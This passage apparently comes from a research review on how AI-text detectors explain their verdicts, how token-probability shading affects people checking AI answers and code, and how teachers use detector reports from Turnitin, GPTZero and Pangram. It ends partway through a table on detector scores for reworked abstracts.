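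*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting AI text from explaining the verdict. A classifier combines 22 measurements, including sentence-level scores based on Fast-DetectGPT. SHAP estimates how much each measurement contributed to the verdict, and a language model describes the largest contributions. Its instructions forbid it to present them as proof of authorship. Two other language models checked 500 of these explanations and found them faithful to the detector's evidence in 98.6% and 94.5% of their valid judgements.

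The two judges seldom objected to the same explanation, and their agreement was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more lenient judge also belonged to the same model family as the writer. More importantly, an explanation can be faithful even when the verdict is wrong. The classifier mislabelled 71 of 1,340 human texts as machine-written, and in those cases a faithful explanation accurately describes why it did so. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the explanations improve anyone's judgement.

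A simpler approach is to ask a chatbot who wrote a text and have it explain its answer. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, did this with six language models. Three of the paper's co-authors, all computer science undergraduates, then judged whether each explanation in a sample was sound. The table combines their published counts for 100 human and 100 machine texts per model.

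| Model | Correct verdicts with a flawed explanation | Wrong verdicts with a flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 of 142 (35%) | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 of 116 (38%) | 67 of 84 (80%) |
| Qwen2 72B | 43 of 129 (33%) | 57 of 71 (80%) |

At least a third of the correct verdicts came with a bad reason. Some explanations cited features that weren't there, such as repetitive sentences. More often they cited real features that prove little, such as technical vocabulary. Allowing the models to answer "undecided" somewhat improved both the verdicts and the explanations. Ji and colleagues had people grade the explanations, but didn't measure whether reading them helped anyone judge a text better.

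These models are now old, but somewhat newer ones were still unreliable on a similar task in *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 classified about 66% of texts correctly and Gemini 3 Pro about 73%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers' own small model, trained to give a reason before each verdict, was right 95% of the time. They tested how well its reasons fitted its verdicts but did not measure readers' decisions.

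### Whether familiar reasons are easier to check

The argument for similar passages and written reasons is that people can check them without understanding token ranks or SHAP values. Plain language does help readers check whether a feature is in the text. But they also have to check whether machines produce that feature more often than people do, and plain language often doesn't help with that.

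One of TELL's annotations points out a contradiction in a description of a file-sharing system, where one computer acts as "both the server and the other as the client". A reader can confirm the contradiction in seconds. A machine did write that text, but people also write muddled technical descriptions, and the annotation doesn't show how often, so a reader who confirms the contradiction still doesn't know who wrote the text.

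Ji's results suggest that most problems arise at this second check. Invented features made up only 2% to 6% of the flaws in explanations when the verdict was correct, and 10% to 19% when it was wrong. The other flaws mostly involved vague, superficial or irrelevant features, which readers may not recognise as flaws. In one example, the model took the grammatical error in "The book were interesting" as a sign of machine writing. The error is real, but such mistakes are more common in human writing.

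Readers may also understand a feature without knowing how it affects the verdict. In the data behind NotAI.AI, an average sentence length below about 20 tokens generally counted towards "machine", 20 to 27 towards "human", and 29 to 36 towards "machine" again. Readers could not easily guess this pattern, or check it from a single essay. A more varied vocabulary also generally counted towards "machine", although some of the researchers in Weng's study had complained that machine abstracts lacked variety.

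Readers may be least likely to properly check a reason that matches what they already believe. The Czech participants studied by Milička and colleagues initially expected machine text to be stylistically rigid, and the inexperienced readers in Russell's study treated formal or uncommon words as signs of AI. If a detector wrongly accuses a student and gives "formal, structured language" as the reason, such readers will find that language in the text and feel that they have verified the verdict.

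In an example from Su and colleagues, two models cited simple sentences as evidence for opposite verdicts on the same text, a short story that a person wrote about a man named Dallas vacationing in Florida. Su and colleagues' detector correctly classified it as human-written, citing its very simple sentences and casual voice. GPT-5.2 classified it as machine-written, citing its very simple, generic sentences. Either explanation would sound reasonable on its own, and a reader who saw only one would have little reason to suspect that the same simplicity could support the opposite verdict.

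Readers also can't rely on a mismatch between verdict and reason to spot a detector's mistakes, because the reasons can support wrong verdicts almost as clearly as correct ones. Su and colleagues removed the words "AI" and "human" from their detector's reasons and trained a simple classifier to work out the verdict from what remained. The classifier identified the verdict 99.9% of the time when the detector was correct and 97.8% of the time when the detector was wrong.

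These findings make it plausible that fluent reasons persuade people to accept wrong verdicts, but they don't show how often it happens. Creo and Ranganath warn that explanations can anchor readers to a wrong answer, citing experiments on other tasks. A direct test would give readers the same wrong verdicts with and without written reasons and count how many they accepted, but none of these studies did this.

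Some evidence also favours written reasons. In Ji's sample, 92 of the 102 sound explanations from GPT-4o came with a correct verdict, compared with 50 of the 98 flawed ones. Readers who could recognise a flawed explanation would therefore know when to distrust the verdict. But in at least part of the study, the raters knew who had written the texts. That makes a flawed explanation much easier to spot, and a teacher reading a student's essay wouldn't have that knowledge.

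Similar passages and feature charts help more with the second check, because they show how both people and machines write. A written reason could do the same if it came with matching examples from people and machines. A reader told that "tells the story of a young" is typical of AI could then see how many book reviews written by people contain it.

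## The same probabilities used to check answers and code

Some tools colour the words of an AI's answer by token probability to show where the answer may be wrong. The reader already knows that a machine wrote the text and wants to know which parts to check. Experiments have had mixed results. Shading every word of a medical answer made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate, and shading improbable code didn't help programmers. Colouring only the numbers in answers about cars more than doubled accuracy, but the researchers had arranged the task so that wrong numbers would usually be improbable.

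### Improbable words and wrong words

There is good reason to expect low-probability answers to be wrong more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess when they are uncertain because training and testing reward guessing over saying they don't know. A model that hasn't learned someone's birth date will spread its probability over many dates, so whichever date it gives will have a low probability. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar link in code completion, where the tokens a model was most uncertain about were significantly more likely to be wrong.

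Two recent tools rely on this link. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a five-colour display for auditors, including dark green for probabilities of at least 0.8 and light green for 0.6 to 0.8. The display is meant to let people who don't know the mathematics see immediately when a model is "guessing". *LLMbench* (2026) describes a display that leaves tokens with probabilities above roughly 0.7 unmarked and shades the others from yellow to deep red.

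Displays for checking answers and code have better data than GLTR has for a pasted essay, because the probabilities come from the model that wrote the output and take the user's prompt into account. But they are still probabilities of particular words, and a correct word can be improbable. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give the example of naming a new variable in a program. Many names would work, so none of them can have a high probability. A programmer may still take the low probability as a warning.

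The relevant quantity would be the total probability of all the tokens that would be correct at that point:

P(next token is correct) = Σ P(token), summed over every correct token

If ten names are equally suitable and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, their probabilities add up to 1, so any name it picks will be suitable. But the display shows 0.1 for that name and shades it. If the next line of code needs "<=" and the model gives "<" a probability of 0.95, the probability of a correct token is at most 0.05, but the display leaves the incorrect "<" unshaded. The display can't calculate the total probability of the correct tokens, because that requires knowing which tokens are correct.

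Confident mistakes like the second one are common, at least in small models. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected trivia questions that several open models could answer correctly, then varied the prompts slightly so that the models got some of them wrong. They chose the cut-off for high certainty to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. Even so, between 9% and 43% of the errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty, and many correct answers had low certainty.

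One measure of certainty was the probability of the answer's first token. By that measure, the model Mistral made 18% of its errors on one set of questions, and 40% on another, with high certainty. A measure that groups differently worded answers by meaning reduced these figures to 11% and 20%. The problem therefore arises partly because token probabilities treat wording and content alike, but a model can also assign high probability to a wrong meaning. The percentages cover only errors on questions the model was able to answer, not all its errors.

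### Shading a medical answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran the largest test of word-level shading, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people in the United States eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had university degrees and had used chatbots before, but none worked in medicine. They could follow links in the AI's answer or search Google before choosing between two options, and they rated their confidence each time.

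The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions:

- *No uncertainty shown.* People saw only the answer.
- *Words.* Each word had a red background, which was darker the less probable the word was. People could point at a word to see its value, or set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stood out.
- *Reasoning steps.* A diagram connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score based on the model's own estimate.
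- *Whole answer.* A bar showed a single uncertainty score that the model had given its answer.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

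Only the word-level shading significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI. It raised agreement by about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so the two effects cancelled out and accuracy stayed about the same. None of the differences in accuracy were significant.

The rise on wrong answers is less certain than the overall rise. A separate breakdown in the paper shows a larger rise on wrong answers, from 47% to 58%, but the shading's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The overall rise met the usual 5% threshold for significance, but the researchers compared three displays with the plain version on many measures, so one such result could be due to chance.

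If the effect is real, whether it does harm depends on how often the AI is right. At the agreement rates in the table, the shading would raise people's accuracy from about 79% to 84% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and lower it from about 55% to 52% with one that is right 20% of the time. The shading made people more willing to accept an answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

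People who saw the shaded words did not report more trust in the AI. They rated their confidence in its answers at 3.6 out of 5 on average, the same as the group shown no uncertainty, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed the increase in agreement. The whole-answer and reasoning-step displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 and 3.96, respectively. The drop to 4.16 with shaded words was not significant.

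### Searching and clicking

The shaded words did not significantly change how often people checked answers by searching the web or clicking on links. People who saw the shading also did not check significantly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. A good warning should prompt more checks when the AI is wrong, and it could be useful even if people then failed to correct the answer.

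The reasoning-step diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI, although they agreed with it no more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for looking elsewhere. This explanation fits the behaviour, but the experiment didn't test it.

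The checking that remained was better targeted. With the diagram, people searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People who saw the whole-answer score also reported using web searches more often when the AI was wrong. These two displays used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, while the shaded words used token probabilities, and each version looked different. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the level of detail, the source of the numbers and the design.

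Some participants called the shading of words an "attention guide" that helped them decide what to verify, and one wanted to double-check after seeing a lot of red. Others called it "visual noise" that made the answer harder to read. Across the displays, some people complained that they didn't know how the AI's certainty was calculated, or noticed that it didn't always match the quality of the answer.

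People may have had good reason to agree with the wrong medical answers, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's uncertainty estimates as they were, including any overconfident ones. Agreeing was reasonable if the display showed mostly pale words in those answers, but if many of the crucial words were red, people ignored a useful warning. We can't tell which happened from the published agreement rates.

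### Shading code by probability or by likely edits

In an earlier experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether shading would be more useful if it were based on something other than token probability. They asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Each person did three short Python tasks, one with no shading, one with the least probable tokens shaded, and one with the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit shaded. The researchers randomised the order and the pairing of tasks with shading.

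The researchers predicted edits by watching other programmers correct the same code beforehand, with six working on each program. They shaded a token if at least four of the six had changed or removed it. In the other version, they shaded every token with a probability below about 0.69, a cut-off that marked almost the same number of characters.

| Average result | No shading | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
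|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the shading (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Shading improbable tokens brought no significant benefit over showing plain code. People worked significantly faster when the tokens likely to be edited were shaded than when the improbable ones were, but the improvement over plain code was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of shading made people's code more correct. The times are harder to interpret because a 10-minute limit stopped 70% of participants who had no shading or saw improbable tokens shaded, and 44% of those who saw likely edits shaded.

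The programmers' edits show more clearly why marking likely edits was more useful than marking improbable tokens. Programmers changed or removed 65% of the tokens marked as likely edits, while those who saw no shading changed 47% of the same tokens, so the marks apparently had a considerable effect. They changed 26% of improbable tokens with the marks and 23% without. Programmers mostly disregarded these marks, and one said there were so many that they were "noise, so I completely ignored it".

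One task was to convert a number to base 7. Codex's program was almost right, but it added an unwanted 0 to every result. The display based on edit predictions marked only that 0. The probability display marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", where the program could have continued in several ways. It showed the model's choices accurately but was little help in finding the bug.

Deleting the 0 made the program pass the supplied tests, but it still lacked code for a special case. Three of the nine people who saw likely edits marked submitted it with this fault, as did three of the ten who saw improbable tokens marked and two of the eleven who saw plain code. Neither display could mark the missing code, because it had no tokens to shade.

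The edit predictions also had an advantage no ordinary tool would have, because they came from watching people fix the same programs used in the test. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to predict which parts of a program needed changing before anyone had corrected it. They had models write programs, used stronger models to find the smallest repair that passed a set of tests, and recorded which lines and tokens the repair changed. They then trained a predictor on a small model's internal states as it processed the code.

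Gros and Devanbu wanted calibrated predictions, meaning that about 30% of the lines given a 30% chance of needing a change should really need one. They measured the average squared error, known as the Brier score, and compared it with that of a lazy forecaster who gives every line the same chance:

skill = 1 − (predictor's error / lazy forecaster's error)

If 10% of lines need a change, a forecaster who always predicts a 10% chance has an error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The best predictors had a skill of about 0.2 for lines, which would reduce the error to 0.072. This is an improvement, but the predictions are still far less accurate than the near-perfect marks Vasconcelos's programmers saw. Gros and Devanbu did not test whether predictions this accurate are enough to help people fix code.

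### Where shading helped

The best result for token probabilities comes from Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 120 people to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers, another saw improbable measurements in red and probable ones in green, and a third saw only the red coloring. The tool marked a number as improbable if its token probability was 50% or less.

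All three groups did well on two easy comparisons. On a hard one, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, accuracy was 26% for people who saw plain answers, 58% for those who saw both colours and 53% for those who saw only red. The colours helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw colours and began by asking the tool to compare the cars directly, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on an easy one. Almost nobody who saw plain answers asked one on either task.

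This display avoided the variable-name problem because each measurement had one correct value. It also marked only the numbers people needed for the decision. But the researchers had arranged for the tool's mistakes to have low confidence, and they had supplied the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the hard task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the correct measurement. The experiment shows that people can respond well to a reliable warning when checking is easy, but it doesn't show how often token probabilities would provide one.

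Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit in *QE4PE*, which studied professional translators correcting machine translations into Italian and Dutch. One display marked the words whose log probabilities varied most across ten runs of the translation model with parts of it randomly switched off. Others used a trained error detector or the corrections of earlier translators. No display made people consistently faster. But the researchers had inserted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and wrong numbers, and translators who saw any kind of marks corrected 16% to 20% more of them than translators who saw none. Only the log-probability display marked all 13.

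Most of the translators said the marks weren't useful and hadn't helped them find errors, even though the marks probably did help. In the detector experiments described earlier, people liked LIME's explanations even though their predictions got worse. People's ratings of a display are therefore not a reliable guide to its effect.

### Colours that show a match with a source

Colours can also show whether a statement agrees with a source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. Each person used a plain version of the assistant and one that underlined quotations in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely they matched the source. The underlines did not use token probabilities, so a fluent invented quotation could still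 be underlined in red.

Average trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7 with the underlines, a significant increase. People pointed at citations or quotations about 21 times each, up from 3. This comparison overstates the underlines' effect, because 95% of this activity was on the underlined quotations, which did not respond to the pointer in the plain version. People opened 2.6 source documents on average instead of 1.8, but this difference could easily be chance.

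The colours did direct attention to the doubtful quotations. People who pointed at both kinds looked at each doubtful quotation 3.2 times on average and each well-matched one 0.9 times. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found 79 incorrect, mostly because the assistant had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. They didn't measure whether people left such quotations out of their stories, so the effect on decisions is unknown. The version with underlines also let people jump straight to the quoted passage, which may account for some of the extra trust.

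### Why shading might increase agreement

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shaded words reassure people about the rest of the answer. A reader who sees a few red words may assume the AI would have marked any other problem, and so accept the unshaded text. Several programmers in Vasconcelos's study described thinking this way. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." LLMbench's display might encourage the same assumption, since it leaves high-probability tokens unmarked.

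No experiment has directly tested this explanation, but two provide relevant figures. If programmers took unmarked code as approved, they should have edited it less than those who saw the same code without any shading. Vasconcelos's averages imply that programmers changed about 13% of the tokens that the edit predictions left unmarked, whether or not they saw the marks. With the marks visible, they changed about 19% of the tokens that the probability display left unmarked, compared with about 20% of the same tokens without the marks. These rough calculations show no sign of the effect, but they cover all edits and might miss a change in how often people caught errors.

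The translators' results differed by language. By a similar calculation, Dutch translators who saw the uncertainty marks edited about 8% of the unmarked text, while those who saw no marks edited 12% of the same text. Italian translators edited 11% with the marks and 4% without them. Only three translators per language used each display, so individual differences could explain both results.

Another possibility is that any added detail makes an answer look more carefully produced. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting random words made people follow a classifier more often, which supports this idea for that task. The medical experiment had no group with random shading. Its participants didn't report more confidence in the AI, which counts against a general increase in trust, but they could have changed their behaviour without noticing.

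The location of the red may matter too. Suppose a medical answer has red on "typically" and "often", where many other words would fit, and none on a wrong drug name. A reader who checks the red words and finds nothing wrong could reasonably conclude that the red marks only trivial uncertainty. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by comparing answers that have the same amount of red, on important words in some and unimportant words in others.

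### What carries over to judging authorship

People can mistake an improbable word for a suspicious one whether they use token probabilities to judge authorship or to check answers and code, but the same correction won't work for both. Fast-DetectGPT corrects for context, so a name chosen from ten equally good ones doesn't look surprising. A birthday that a model picked from 365 equally likely dates wouldn't look surprising either. That is sensible for judging authorship, because the date is weak evidence of who wrote the text, but it means someone checking facts gets no warning that the model was guessing.

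The two tasks also need different amounts of evidence. Authorship evidence builds up over hundreds of words, but an error can be a single token, such as the wrong comparison sign in a program. That error can do harm even if the rest of the text is predictable on average. A display that is poor at finding errors could therefore still be useful for judging authorship, and Vasconcelos's results are no evidence that GLTR's colours don't work for that purpose.

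The rise in agreement in the medical experiment doesn't apply directly to GLTR either, because GLTR gives readers no answer to agree with. It is more relevant to a tool that shows a detector's verdict beside the coloured text. Shading might make readers more willing to accept the verdict, right or wrong, but nobody has tested this with token probabilities.

People who use both kinds of display could also confuse the colours. Someone used to checking chatbot answers, where red is a warning, might become more suspicious on seeing a student's unusual words in red, even though red in GLTR suggests a human author. The experiments don't provide an estimate of how often this would happen.

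The success with car measurements is the hardest result to apply to judging who wrote a text. People who saw a red number knew exactly what to look up, and asking a second question usually gave them the right value. Readers can't check a purple word in an essay this way, because no search or test of that word will show who wrote it.

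## Detector reports in schools and universities

Teachers who check essays for AI writing usually see a commercial detector's report, which gives a score and highlights passages. The highlights resemble GLTR's colours, but they don't show token probabilities, and detector companies warn against treating them as proof of cheating. Most evidence on how teachers act on these reports concerns the score.

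### What the percentage measures

Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, added an AI detector in 2023. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, the percentage at the top of a report is the share of "qualifying text" that was probably AI-generated. Only prose sentences in paragraphs qualify, so bullet points, tables, poems and code don't count. If a 1,500-word lab report contains 1,000 words of qualifying prose and the detector marks 400 of them, the score is 40%, although the marked words make up only about 27% of the document.

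GPTZero classifies each document as a whole as AI, Mixed or Human, and the percentage it shows is its confidence in that class. A score of "100% AI" therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote every sentence. The company puts the error rate at under 2% for results it labels "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident" and 14% or more for "uncertain".

Pangram divides a text into segments and sorts them into four categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. Its percentage is the share of the text that is AI-generated or AI-assisted, as Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains. The same number can therefore mean different things:

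| Report | What "40% AI" means |
|---|---|
| Turnitin | 40% of the qualifying prose is probably AI-generated |
| GPTZero | The detector is 40% confident that the whole document is AI-generated |
| Pangram | About 40% of the text is AI-generated or AI-assisted |

All three companies have changed their reports in ways that make them harder to misread. Turnitin found that false positives were more common among low scores, and its *AI Writing Detection* describes an asterisk that warns readers of this. Since July 2024, Turnitin's reports have shown only the asterisk for scores from 1% to 19%, with no number or highlights. Its *AI writing detection in the classic report view* says the change is meant "to reduce misinterpretation". The highlighting therefore jumps from none at 19% to a fifth of an essay's prose at 20%. Pangram, by contrast, advises that where a policy forbids all use of AI, even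 a score of 15% "likely requires investigation".

GPTZero used to classify texts only as human or AI. In January 2024, it added a mixed class and warned users that the AI probability might look lower than before, because part of it had moved to the new class. Pangram's older reports divided texts into overlapping chunks, and users often asked why a passage was marked as both AI and human. *Introducing the New Result Page* (Pan, 2025) announced a version whose segments don't overlap.

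### What a highlighted passage means

Turnitin and Pangram highlight passages that their detectors classify as AI writing. GPTZero's Advanced Scan instead highlights the sentences that most affected the verdict on the whole document, in yellow if they pushed it towards AI and in green if they pushed it towards human. These are attribution highlights, like SHAP's, but for sentences rather than words. A sentence can look machine-written without having much effect on the verdict, and GPTZero's *Understanding AI Detection Results with Deep Analysis* calls the two kinds of highlighting "fundamentally different concepts".

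GLTR's colours show token ranks rather than any detector's verdict, and they aren't a guide to how the commercial detectors work. Pangram doesn't use perplexity, and GPTZero stopped using it for detection in autumn 2023, according to a July 2026 update to its help page. (Epoch AI's 2026 description of GPTZero as a perplexity-based detector, mentioned earlier, seems to be out of date.)

Detectors also use the same colours to mean different things. Green words in GLTR suggest machine writing, but green sentences in Advanced Scan count as evidence of a human author. Purple words in GLTR suggest a human author, but in the exam platform described in Inspera's *AI Content Prediction (Pangram)*, a purple line beside a passage means that AI may have generated it. Turnitin's main guide describes blue highlights, while its *How should I review the AI Writing report?* describes cyan for AI-generated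 text and purple for AI-generated text that was also paraphrased by AI.

A passage's highlight can depend on text that comes after it. In GLTR, a word's colour depends only on the words before it when GPT-2 does the scoring, but in GPTZero, editing an essay's conclusion could once change the highlights in its introduction. GPTZero later limited the analysis to chunks of several hundred words, according to Adam's *How We're Making Advanced Scan Highlighting Even More Accurate*. The same passage can still get one score in a full essay and another on its own. Based on a few informal trials of Pangram 4.1, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) also questions whether a detector's output is informative about a passage independently of its context. A teacher who copies a marked paragraph into an accusation letter is therefore quoting a result that might change if the detector were run on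 that paragraph alone.

Deleting a strongly marked sentence doesn't always lower GPTZero's score, because the detector considers the whole document, including unmarked sentences, and other sentences may then matter more. Adam suggests checking whether a confident verdict depends on only a few sentences. If it reverses when they are removed, it may not be stable.

GPTZero and Pangram also mark phrases that AI overuses. Pangram finds them by counting word sequences in large collections of human and AI documents, so its marks reflect a comparison with human writing, which GLTR's colours don't. But the marks are separate from Pangram's detection model, and Pangram notes that common AI phrases alone don't lead to an AI verdict. GPTZero also cautions that a marked phrase doesn't mean AI generated the text. An essay can have several marked phrases and still get a human verdict, which could confuse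 a teacher who thinks the verdict is based on them.

GPTZero's written reasons pose a similar problem. In *Introducing Natural Language Explanations in Advanced Scan*, Thomas describes tags such as "Robotic Formality" and "Run-On Sentences" for AI writing and "Direct Quotes" for human writing. A classifier that used only these features was about 90% accurate, so they carry information about authorship. However, that classifier isn't the main detector, and Thomas presents the tags only as "potential contributing reasons".

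GPTZero and Pangram recommend using highlights to start an inquiry. GPTZero suggests asking whether a sentence sounds like something the student would typically write, and says it doesn't intend the feature for punishing students by picking out passages. Pangram recommends meeting with the writer to go through the highlighted segments and ask how they drafted the text.

### What teachers and students do with the reports

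The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties, found in a representative national poll that more than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used AI detectors during 2024–25. NPR reported the figure in *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (December 2025). It doesn't measure how often teachers used the tools or how many students they accused as a result.

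Some school districts pay for detectors. Broward County in Florida, with more than 230,000 students, is spending over $550,000 on a three-year Turnitin contract, and Shaker Heights in Ohio pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers. Teachers can also use detectors on their own. Prince George's County in Maryland doesn't pay for one and advises its staff not to rely on them, but one of its teachers used a detector to accuse 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz of using AI.

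The teacher sent Ostovitz a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about music. At face value, this means she probably hadn't. Edward Tian, GPTZero's co-founder, told NPR that a score below 50% from his company's tool means the text is more likely human. Ostovitz denied using AI and asked the teacher to try another detector, but the teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. Her mother met the teacher in November and said afterwards that the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. The teacher said they had never seen Ostovitz's message.

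John Grady, a teacher in Shaker Heights, uses detector scores more carefully. He runs every essay through GPTZero, and if the score is above 50%, he checks the revision history for how long the student worked and how many edits they made. He questions students who made few edits and spent little time writing, and says about 75% of those who used AI admit it. Those students then have to rewrite the essay for less credit. The 75% is a rough estimate, because Grady can't be sure about the students who deny using AI. The admissions also don't measure GPTZero's accuracy by itself, because he checks the revision history before he questions anyone.

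None of the teachers' decisions that NPR describes involve highlights, but highlights may affect how students write. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they identify as possibly AI-generated, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. GPTZero says that editing the whole document can change the score more than editing only the highlighted sentences, so at least for that detector, her method is an inefficient way to avoid suspicion.

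Earlier accounts come mainly from the accused. *Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023) collected 49 Reddit posts by students accused of using ChatGPT, along with the discussions that followed. Most of the students said the accusation was false. They treated it much like a legal case, gathering evidence and planning their arguments, and questioned why their teachers trusted software more than them. Students and teachers also disagreed about what counted as cheating. The posts date from the first months after ChatGPT's release, when detectors were new and some teachers used worse methods. One professor failed a whole class because ChatGPT had said it wrote their work.

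These accounts show how a false accusation can affect a student, but they aren't enough to estimate how common false accusations are. In most cases only the student knows who wrote the text, and a guilty student has a reason to deny using AI. Students who were rightly caught also have less reason to post about it. No dispute arises when a teacher ignores a high score or when an AI-written essay goes undetected. Even if 40 of the 49 students were innocent, calculating the rate of false accusations would require knowing how many accusations were made in total.

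Teachers see the highlights and the score together, so these accounts also can't show how much each influenced them. Researchers could separate the two by asking instructors to think aloud as they read real reports, or by randomly removing the highlights from some reports. Neither kind of study seems to have been published.

### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

A preregistered grading experiment offers better evidence about whether teachers defer to a machine's score. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong grade, which they randomly labelled as coming from AI or from a human. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, and that each saw work in their own subject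 with a checklist of which parts were right and wrong.

The grade was always 5 out of 10. For some teachers the work deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and for others it deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. The teachers then gave a grade of their own. Goulas and colleagues measured the remaining error:

gap = |teacher's final grade − correct grade|

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 22% further below the correct grade if the suggestion was labelled as coming from AI rather than a colleague. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

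The AI label influenced the teachers even though they rated AI less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most said they didn't want to use it for grading. Goulas and colleagues estimate that over half of the label's effect on harsh grades came from teachers seeing the algorithm as more able and more responsible in that situation. This estimate is less secure than the 22% figure, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but only measured the teachers' perceptions. The label's effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers.

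An AI detector's flag is also a harsh judgement from a machine, so teachers might accept it more readily than a colleague's suspicion. But the experiment was about the quality of an answer, not who wrote it, and it did not include highlights. Its teachers could also work out the right grade from a checklist, which no detector report provides. Without one, a teacher might defer to the score even more, or might trust it less because they can't check it. The experiment also compared an AI's score with a person's, not with no score, so the 22% doesn't measure the full influence of a suggested grade.

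### The dispute over misconduct cases

Some critics, including Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues in *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026), want universities to stop using detectors in misconduct decisions altogether. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, also recommends against using detectors to assess students. It points out that a plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied, while a detector gives only an estimate. It also warns that users may treat that estimate as definitive even when they know its limits, which is roughly what happened with the harsh grades in Greece. Another concern is that teachers scrutinise flagged students much more closely than everyone else, although detectors usually miss more AI texts than they wrongly flag.

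Defenders mostly agree that a score shouldn't decide a case. Tian told NPR that GPTZero isn't "a punishment tool", and Turnitin says that its results should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Broward's director of innovative learning said that the district uses Turnitin for conversation and feedback rather than grading, and that it saves teachers time. Defenders argue that a flag leads to a fair conversation that might not happen otherwise. This works for a teacher like Grady, but the software doesn't require teachers to have that conversation, as Ostovitz found.

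The defenders' case has become stronger as detectors have improved. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of the fully AI-generated documents in the paper's collection and flagged none of the fully human ones. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher tested 278 reading responses that students had written before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram rated all of them human. With no errors in 278 independent tests, the false-positive rate is probably below about 1%.

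Pangram's own figures are lower still. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report false positives on 0.02% of nearly 63,000 pieces of English academic writing and on none of the 91 TOEFL essays that older detectors often flagged. They caution that a public benchmark isn't reliable once companies can train on it, and the TOEFL essays have been public since 2023. If error rates on students' essays are close to these, few of the detector's flags will be false, even in a class where few students use AI. Many criticisms of detectors rest on tests of older or weaker ones.

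Better detection of AI text doesn't help a teacher decide whether a student who used AI for editing did anything wrong. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rework 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, then counted how many scored at least 0.5 on Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero.

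| Abstracts | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
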